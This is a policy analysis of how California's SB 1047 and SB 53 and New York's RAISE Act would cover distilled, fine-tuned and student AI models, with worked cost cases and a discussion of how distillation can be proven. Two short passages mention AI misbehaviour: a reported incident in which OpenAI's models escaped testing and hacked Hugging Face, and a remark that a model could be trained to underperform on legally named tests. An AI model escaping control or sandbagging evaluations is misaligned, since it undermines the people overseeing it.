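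The laws differ more in how much computing or spending the firm could do before it acquired duties. SB 1047 would have made it a developer once it used 3 × 10^25 operations, which cost $42 million at $2 per chip-hour and $57 million at the October transaction price. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, more than three times as many. Under the first RAISE Act, the firm acquired duties only after spending over $100 million on frontier models.

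### Case 6: a rival's student

A rival pretrains its own 200-billion-weight model on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^25 operations and costs $67 million. The rival then buys 20 billion tokens of the frontier model's answers through the developer's commercial interface and fine-tunes its model on them. The fine-tuning takes 2.4 × 10^22 operations and costs about $33,000. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the answers cost another $500,000.

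SB 1047 would not have covered the student model, because it contains no copy of the frontier model and took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. SB 53 doesn't cover it either, because its training used too few operations. Proof that the rival distilled it from a frontier model would not change either result.

Under the first RAISE Act, proof of distillation could have made the student a frontier model. The $5 million floor applied to the compute cost of the whole model, so the rival's pretraining would have taken it far over the floor if pretraining was part of the final training run. The $500,000 spent on answers would not have counted, because the act counted only the cost of computing used in that run. Payments for training data can be large. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory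 from the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. When a reported cost is that close to $5 million, coverage could depend on which costs the floor includes.

The rival would have had duties only after spending more than $100 million on frontier models. At $2 per chip-hour, one such student model costs $67 million, so the rival would have become a large developer when it trained its second. At the advertised October price, one costs $118 million, so the first would have made the rival a large developer.

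New York's definition covered distillation whether or not the frontier model's developer had permitted it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates authorized from adversarial distillation, and CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI and others sell distillation tools to business customers. Under New York's definition, a regulator would not have had to prove a breach of contract, but would still have had to prove that the rival trained on the frontier model's answers.

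### Proving distillation

In New York, the attorney general would have had to prove distillation in a civil case, normally by showing that it more likely than not had occurred. The evidence could come from the student's developer, the teacher's developer or the student model.

#### The developer's records

Training code, data inventories and invoices show which model's answers a developer used and how many. These records would usually settle cases 2 and 3, where one company ran both models. The first RAISE Act didn't require anyone to keep them. A large developer had to retain its safety protocol and test results while it deployed the model and for five years afterward, but not a list of its training data. A drafter could add: *a developer must record each model whose output it used in training, and the amount used.* This duty would help less in case 6, where the rival may be abroad and beyond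 the practical reach of a state subpoena.

#### Access logs

The developer of the teacher model can see who bought its outputs. Most of the public accusations of the past two years rest on this kind of evidence. OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models. Just Security quotes OpenAI's disclosure to a House committee, which said DeepSeek employees "developed code to access U.S. AI models".

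Anthropic gave more detail about its methods in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It compared IP addresses and request metadata, and found DeepSeek accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronized patterns. It used the metadata to trace activity to individual DeepSeek researchers, and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fit its published product plans, and MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

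By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had extended the accusation to seven Chinese companies. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. By comparison, the models distilled from R1 were trained on about 800,000 examples. Anthropic also asserts that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. A regulator would need to establish that link, because logs alone show only that someone collected the answers.

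Logs can also fail to identify a company that buys transcripts. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of ordinary users' conversations with Claude from vendors that had saved them. The logs of those conversations contain nothing about SenseTime. A similar problem arises when several companies share a pool of fraudulent accounts. Some of the accounts that Anthropic connected to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

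The timing of requests matters too, because a model can't have learned from answers that its developer collected after finishing it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, describes OpenAI's September 30 accusation against people working for Moonshot. OpenAI saw low-level activity from July 1, then 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. By July 28, when it stopped the operation, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. But Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on July 16, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. The busiest part of the campaign could therefore have helped a later model, but not the version of Kimi K3 already released.

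OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related, and Johnson notes that OpenAI's post gave no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot. OpenAI told the reporter it was withholding more information for security reasons. That may be sensible for a company defending its systems, but a court would need the evidence. Earlier that summer, after the White House had accused Moonshot, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Kimi K3 was distilled (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

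The federal advisory also has a problem with dates. The NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The list might fit later versions of V3, but it can't be right for the original R1. A regulator would have to name the exact version of both the student model and the teacher model.

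China's commerce ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but the volume and detail of its evidence make large-scale collection of Claude's answers likely. How much of any particular model's ability came from those answers is much less certain.

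Under the first RAISE Act, proving that a model was copied might not have been enough to show that it was covered, because the teacher's training also had to exceed 10^26 operations and $100 million. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 stayed below that compute threshold. The advisory's list of Moonshot's teachers includes gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. A regulator would have needed the teacher's developer's training records as well as its logs.

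#### Fingerprint and provenance tests

Researchers have developed tests for traces of one model in another model's answers. The tests don't require access to the second model's weights or training data, so they could reveal distillation even when a company bought the transcripts it trained on from a reseller.

Tests for descent are the more accurate kind so far. *Witness Overlap*, a September 2026 study, tested 176 language models with a method that Nikolic and colleagues published in 2025. It reports that the method identified 146 of 160 models derived from a known original (91%) and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. Such a test would help in cases 1 and 5 if someone hid where a model came from. The study doesn't establish that the method would work on a student model trained from random weights.

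To detect students, the teacher's developer can plant a faint statistical pattern in the teacher's answers, often by using a secret key to favor certain words. A student that learns from enough of those answers picks up the pattern. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) takes this approach and reports a p-value, which limits the false positive rate. At a threshold of 5%, the test should flag 5% of models that never learned from the protected teacher.

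*Watermark Basins* (2026) measured its own test's false-positive rates with 100 secret keys and 65 combinations of an innocent model and a randomness setting, and the rates matched the chosen thresholds. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), an 8-billion-weight Llama model trained on 40,000 passages from a marked teacher picked up the teacher's pattern. But students of an unmarked teacher triggered the test slightly more often than the intended 1%, so a fair test has to include students of other teachers among its innocent comparisons.

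A 1% false positive rate would be too high for mass screening. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, 20 of which learned from the protected teacher, and the test catches 90% of those. It would flag 18 of the 20 and about 10 of the other 980, so over a third of the flagged models would be flagged wrongly. The test is much more useful for checking a company that access logs already give reason to suspect.

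A positive result also doesn't show how much the student learned. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a fingerprint tied to one subject, in this case school mathematics. When 50 of a student's 1,000 training examples came from that subject, the fingerprint appeared in 57 of 100 test answers, above the 22 needed to claim a match. With 800 examples it appeared in 93, and with none it never appeared. Fifty marked examples were therefore enough for detection, far fewer than it would take to transfer a frontier model's abilities. This test could not have proved that distillation "produced" the student, as New York's clause required.

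The tests rely on assumptions that would be hard to meet in a lawsuit. *Stemma* (2026), for example, assumes access to the original model's word probabilities and a suspect model that nobody has altered to evade the test. The original model's developer would have to grant that access, and the accused company would have strong reason to alter its model. A planted pattern also doesn't help with answers collected before the developer introduced it.

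The tester must also make sure they are testing the right model. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic over ten days and presented Claude's responses to customers as Kimi's. Anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service during that period might have found Claude's fingerprint because Claude had written the answers. For an open-weight model, the tester can avoid this problem by downloading the weights and running them.

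For case 6, the most convincing evidence would combine logs that connect the rival to the purchases, a fingerprint in its downloaded model, and records showing how it used the answers. Without those usage records, a regulator could probably prove that some distillation took place but would struggle to prove that it produced the student model.

### Results

The table gives the most likely result for each case. "Student" means a model that contains none of the teacher's weights.

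| Case | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act as signed (repealed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quantized copy of a frontier model | Derivative; original developer responsible | Frontier model; no duties for an outside modifier | Frontier model; duties only for a large developer |
| 2. Student with 8 billion weights | Neither class | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model at $1 million; possibly one at $18 million |
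| 3. Student with 70 billion weights | Neither class | Not a frontier model | Frontier model if its capabilities are similar to the teacher's; duties only for a large developer |
| 4a. Two training stages, one company | Covered model if both stages count | Frontier model; the company is a frontier developer | Frontier model if both stages count |
| 4b. Two training stages, two companies | Probably neither class | Probably a frontier model, but apparently without a frontier developer | Probably not a frontier model |
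| 5. Small firm's cheap fine-tune | Neither class, read literally | Frontier model; no duties for the firm | Probably not a frontier model; no duties for the firm |
| 6. Rival's student trained on bought answers | Neither class | Not a frontier model | Frontier model if the state proves distillation from a qualifying teacher; duties only if the rival is a large developer |

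## Other tests a legislature could use, and how the definitions are revised

All three clauses depend on the threshold of 10^26 operations. Even New York's distillation clause applied only to models distilled from a model above that threshold. Anthropic's figures from December 2026 show that the threshold now misses some very capable models, and a legislature that copies any of the clauses will have the same problem. It could instead lower the threshold, or base its test on the share of compute a modifier adds, on what a model can do, or on the company that makes it. California has to consider changes to its definitions by January 1, 2027, and New York has given a state office the power to make rules.

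### What Anthropic's figures mean for SB 53

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and backslashN quotes the company as saying that many took "considerably less". Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress, and notes that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the threshold, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that several earlier Opus models stayed under it.

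If that guess is right, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer, because training one model above the threshold is enough. But SB 53's main duties apply only to frontier models. For an Opus model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, the law would not require Anthropic to provide a transparency report or a summary of catastrophic risks. If the model caused a disaster, the law would encourage but not require the company to report it. New York's replacement act has the same limit. In the New York State Senate's text, even the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers only risk from frontier models. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models, but a company that stopped doing so for models below the threshold would not violate either law.

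Anthropic's count of training operations may differ from the one SB 53 requires. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then releases three updates, each trained from the last with another 1.5 × 10^25. SB 53 counts these runs together, so the total by the third update is 1.05 × 10^26 and that version is a frontier model, although no single run used more than 6 × 10^25. The clarification that backslashN reports establishes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, but not whether each model's figure includes training carried over from an earlier model. Nesov thinks Anthropic probably does continue pretraining existing models, in which case the difference could matter.

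Nesov also speculates that Opus 4.8, one of the smaller models, may have learned partly from Mythos 5. This is unconfirmed, but if true, SB 53 would handle the case badly. One company would own both a teacher model above the threshold and a widely sold student model below it, and the teacher's training would count toward the student only if the student had inherited the teacher's weights.

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that more models could cross SB 53's threshold over time, which might bring in more developers than the legislature intended, and presented the annual review as the remedy. That may still happen as companies buy more chips, but the review now also has to deal with leading models that the threshold no longer covers.

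### Lowering the threshold

The simplest response is to lower the compute threshold. A federal bill that circulated in Congress in October 2026 would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The technology investor David Sacks, who attributes the bill to Anthropic, objected that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 10^25 operations cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, or about $19 million at the October transaction price. A well-funded startup can afford that, so the objection is reasonable unless the law also exempts companies with low revenue from the heavier duties, as SB 53 does.

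A lower threshold would cover fewer distilled models than one might expect. The table shows how it would apply to the three student models in the worked cases.

| Student | Its own training | With the teacher's work on its training data | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights (case 2) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.27 × 10^25 | Only if the teacher's work counts |
| 70 billion weights (case 3) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.83 × 10^25 | Only if the teacher's work counts |
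| Rival's student (case 6) | 4.8 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

The rival's model is covered because of its own pretraining, and would be even if the rival had never bought answers from the frontier model. Whether the other two student models are covered depends on whether the law counts the teacher model's compute, which SB 53 leaves unclear.

### A share of the original's compute

The European Union uses a relative test for those who modify models. Its AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, with heavier duties if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission calls this an indicative criterion,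 and its guidelines do not bind courts.

For the frontier model in the worked cases, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a third of the training compute is 4 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $56 million at $2 per chip-hour. Very few modifiers would reach that threshold, since fine-tuning typically takes under 1% of the compute used for pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes closer. In case 4, the second company spends $35 million to add 2.5 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 8 × 10^25. That is 31% of the original compute, just under a third, so the company does not become a provider.

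The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 used a similar test, at 25%, and had to require developers to disclose enough information for modifiers to apply it. If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission's guidelines instead set the limit at a third of the relevant European threshold. That limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations when the original model poses systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is 10^23, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10^22, or $46,000 of computing.

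The fallback lets a modifier apply the test without anyone's cooperation, but it treats the original as if it had used the minimum training compute needed to qualify. Someone who modifies the 1.2 × 10^26 model without being able to estimate its training compute would become a provider after spending $4.6 million, a twelfth of the threshold if they knew the figure. The original developer's secrecy therefore makes things harder for people who build on its model.

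The relative test also has a weakness at the top of the range. For an original trained with 10^27 operations, a modifier could add 3 × 10^26 and still fall below a third. SB 53 would make that modifier a frontier developer, because it used three times the threshold amount by itself. A drafter who likes the European approach could combine the two: *a person becomes responsible for a modified model once their own training exceeds one third of the original's compute or 10^26 operations, whichever is lower.*

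Under a recital of the EU's AI Act, someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model also has general duties only for the modification. They can, for instance, add to the existing documentation. This limit makes a low threshold easier to defend, since the modifier doesn't have to reconstruct how another company trained the original.

#### Computing spent on synthetic data

A student trained from random weights is not a modification of its teacher, so the one-third rule doesn't apply to it. The AI Act addresses distillation indirectly through another recital, which counts computing used to generate synthetic data toward a model's training total, alongside pretraining and fine-tuning. The list is open-ended and covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, which arguably includes running a teacher over existing text to produce probabilities.

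On that reading, the 8-billion-weight student in case 2 would total 1.27 × 10^25 operations and exceed Europe's threshold for systemic risk, although by itself it would reach only a fourteenth of that threshold.

The same rule barely affects students that learn from written answers alone. Generating the 20 billion tokens that the rival buys in case 6 takes the teacher about 1.6 × 10^22 operations, one three-thousandth of what the rival used for pretraining. Counting synthetic data therefore covers companies that run their own large teacher over trillions of tokens, but has almost no effect on those that collect a smaller set of good answers, as DeepSeek did for R1's students. Neither Europe nor California counts the computing that trained the teacher, though most of a student's ability comes from it.

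### A test of capability

A legislature could avoid questions of ancestry by regulating any model that can do certain dangerous things. SB 1047 originally included a performance test, but it was removed in June 2024. Current laws use compute to determine which developers must write a framework, and then use capability to determine how much care each model needs. New York's replacement act, for example, requires a large frontier developer's framework to define thresholds for identifying models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A capability test would also use capability to determine who must write a framework.

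The approach had some support in California, where Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) after vetoing SB 1047. Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* summarizes the report as saying that a small model that helps design malware would get scrutiny, while a larger one used only for business analytics might not. Such a test would cover a dangerous student model whatever its starting weights, and it would exempt the hospital's medical-notes model without a cost floor.

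Measuring capability is difficult and expensive, however. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one method for biological risk, in which evaluators compare how well novices with and without access to the model carry out a simulated version of the key steps in an attack. A large company can do this for a few flagship models a year, but nobody could do it for the thousands of variants on a hosting site. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expect of them.

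A fixed score would also go out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, with length given as the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025, when Assemblymember Bores introduced the RAISE Act, the best models managed about an hour. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and the paper reports that capabilities were becoming harder to measure. If the bill had defined a frontier model as one that could complete a two-hour task, it would have covered many ordinary models before its replacement took effect.

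A low score is also weak evidence of safety. A little fine-tuning can restore suppressed abilities, so the test would have to include versions of the model that someone has deliberately trained to be dangerous. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests named in the law.

#### Loss as a measure

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recently proposed that AI companies pace their work by limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Measuring it takes little computing and doesn't require knowing how much computing went into training. Kaplan shared Anthropic's figures in reply, but argued that the measure leaves out much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

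Pretraining loss would be a particularly poor test for distilled models. R1's students gained their reasoning ability after pretraining, so the 32-billion-weight student has the same pretraining loss as the Qwen model it started from. A law based on this measure would treat the two models the same, despite what the student learned from R1.

#### Using capability as a second step

Capability works better as the second of two tests. A statute could use an inexpensive sign, such as distillation from a frontier model, to decide who has to run a test, and let the result decide who takes on the full duties. A clause might read: *a developer that knowingly trains a model on the output of a frontier model, at a computing cost above $1 million, must test it for catastrophic risk before release; if the model exceeds the published threshold, it is a frontier model.*

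The wording would spare weak student models most of the paperwork and avoid arguments over whether two models have "similar or equivalent capabilities". A regulator would have to choose the tests and keep them current. The $1 million figure is only an illustration and has the same weakness as New York's $5 million, since the models distilled from R1 cost far less.

### Rules that attach to the company

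A legislature could also regulate companies and apply the duties to everything they build. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They proposed triggers based on features of the developer, such as its total spending on AI research and development. In their view, proxies for a single model's risk go out of date as training methods change, and many risks come from how a company behaves across all its work, including models it never releases.

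Anthropic's figures strengthen the argument about proxies. A company-based rule would cover an Opus model whether its training used 8 × 10^25 operations or 1.2 × 10^26. It would also cover every student model that the company distilled, pruned or built from random weights, without anyone having to reconstruct how it was made. The July 2025 version of SB 53 came close to this, since it would have applied to all the foundation models of any company that had trained one above the threshold.

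Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says the bill applies to a company that spent at least $100 million over the previous year, if it put at least $5 million into one model. Unlike the first RAISE Act, the bill counts more than spending on frontier models, so it could cover a company that spends heavily on models just under 10^26 operations and then distills a rival's flagship model.

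Counting spending one year at a time can miss a company that stays under the threshold every year. In case 6, the rival spends $67 million on its student. If that is most of its budget for the year, it stays under $100 million, and it can do the same the next year. New York's lifetime total would eventually have covered a company that kept training frontier models. A drafter could use the higher of the latest year's spending and a three-year average, and add affiliates' spending together.

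The main objection to company-based rules is that they are too broad. A large company trains many models that pose no catastrophic risk, including small ones such as spam filters, and a rule covering everything it builds would require paperwork for each. A sensible version would let companies exclude such models if they publicly explained why, as the July version of SB 53 did for safety protocols. But someone would still have to judge whether a given student model is dangerous, so the problem of measuring capability would remain.

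These rules also can't cover a small company with a strong student model. Fine-tuning R1's 32-billion-weight student cost about $13,500, including the examples. If a similar method works with a much stronger teacher, the developer could be a startup that spends too little to be covered by any plausible spending test.

### California's review

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review three of the law's definitions by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, and recommend any changes. Those definitions determine which models are frontier models, who counts as a frontier developer and which of those developers are large ones. The department took public comments until the end of May 2026. The entry for *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* in the state's register of agency reports showed no filing as of August.

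The department can only recommend changes, in a report it sends to the legislature under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law. The legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt them, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028. Earlier proposals would have allowed faster updates. SB 1047 would have had an agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, subject to a board's approval. According to a California Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis, an early version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by rulemaking, but that power was removed as one of the changes made to satisfy opponents.

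The statute gives the department a goal for each definition. A frontier model should be one "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and a frontier developer should itself be at the frontier. These goals give the department good grounds to recommend changes that would cover the strongest Claude models again. The grounds for covering distilled models in general are weaker, because most of them are well behind the frontier. To fit the goal, a clause on distilled models would have to be limited to those that come close to a frontier teacher.

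The department must also consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with a federal definition where that suits the act's purposes. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25, California would have a reason to follow. Three further criteria are practical: a developer should be able to tell before training whether it will be covered, the test should be as simple as possible, and people outside the company should be able to verify the result. The table applies these three criteria to the tests discussed here.

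| Test | Known before training | Simple | Verifiable from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, counted as in SB 53 | Yes, for a planned run | Yes, unless several companies trained the model | No |
| A third of the original's compute | Only if the original's compute is known | Mostly | No |
| Capability | No | No | Yes, for anyone with access to the model |
| Company revenue or spending | Mostly | Yes | Revenue often; spending rarely |
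| New York's distillation clause | Partly | No | Rarely |

New York's clause does badly on all three. A developer knows in advance that it plans to distill and roughly what the training will cost, but not whether the student will have "similar or equivalent capabilities". An outsider usually can't know whether the teacher passed the compute and cost tests. Verification depends on access logs, fingerprints and internal records, which seldom provide complete proof.

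The existing compute threshold is no easier to verify than a distillation clause. If public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high, outsiders have probably treated some models as frontier models when they were not. It would be inconsistent to reject a distillation clause because nobody can check it while keeping the compute threshold.

A redrafted clause could meet the criteria much better by defining a qualifying teacher as *any model for which a developer has published a transparency report under this chapter*. Anyone could look that up before training began. The clause could also drop the comparison of capabilities and cover only developers who knowingly used more than a stated amount of the teacher's output. Outsiders would still struggle to verify the amount, so the developer would have to keep records. This definition of a teacher would work only as long as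 developers published reports for their strongest models, which SB 53 no longer requires in every case.

A full company-based rule is harder to introduce through this review. The department could recommend a spending test for frontier developers, but the duties refer to frontier models and are in sections the department has not been instructed to review.

#### Other pressure to amend the law

The legislature may reopen SB 53 for reasons unrelated to distillation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) found that SB 53 didn't cover the incident, and quotes Senator Wiener, who thinks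 it was a mistake to settle for a narrower law than SB 1047.

On November 18, Governor Newsom released recommendations from a state agency and a group of outside experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists independent testing throughout development, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors. None of the proposals changes the compute threshold or mentions distillation, but one would have the state set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that would cover the makers of distilled and fine-tuned models of any size, and the definition of a frontier model would matter much less. It would also cover every startup, so a bill based on it would almost certainly need a threshold.

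In the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, published eight days earlier, Ziosi and colleagues also treat coverage as unsettled. They list which companies the law should cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years. Ball was one of the study's advisers and has since joined OpenAI.

A distillation clause would face political obstacles as well as technical ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed, while those that matched industry practice became law. Reason Foundation wants states to keep their definitions aligned so that companies don't have to follow a dozen different definitions. California could add a clause with less disruption than New York could, because other states already copy California's text.

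### New York's rulemaking power

New York's replacement act lets a new office within the Department of Financial Services adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article". The office could not use this power to make distilled models frontier models again. The statute itself sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, and another section limits the whole article to frontier models. A rule that added distilled models below that threshold would contradict both provisions.

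The clause's history makes such a rule even harder to defend. In *Boreali v. Axelrod*, a 1987 case about smoking restrictions, New York's highest court held that a state health council had exceeded its authority by making policy that belonged to the legislature. One factor was that legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the issue. In this case, the legislature enacted a distillation clause and then repealed it, and a court would probably treat the repeal as a decision the office can't reverse.

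The office has more freedom to ask for information. The act lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that serve safety and transparency, and the act's examples are not exhaustive. A rule could require a large frontier developer to list, in the transparency report for each frontier model, the smaller models it trained on that model's output and the results of any safety tests on them. The duty would concern a frontier model, so it would stay within the article's scope. Another rule could require developers to report large campaigns by outsiders to distill their models, which fall outside the replacement act's definition of an incident.

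Registration is a second option. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement every two years containing "all the information required by the office", so the office could ask which of a company's products learned from its frontier models. The penalty for leaving false information uncorrected is only $1,000 a day, which is very little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but most large companies would probably answer truthfully.

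Neither route would impose duties on an outsider that has trained no frontier model, such as the rival in case 6, so imposing them would take an amendment. From January 1, 2028, the office must report yearly to the governor and legislative leaders and include any changes to the act that it recommends. Unlike California's department, the office has no instruction to review the definitions and no list of criteria to apply, so it would have to raise distillation on its own initiative.
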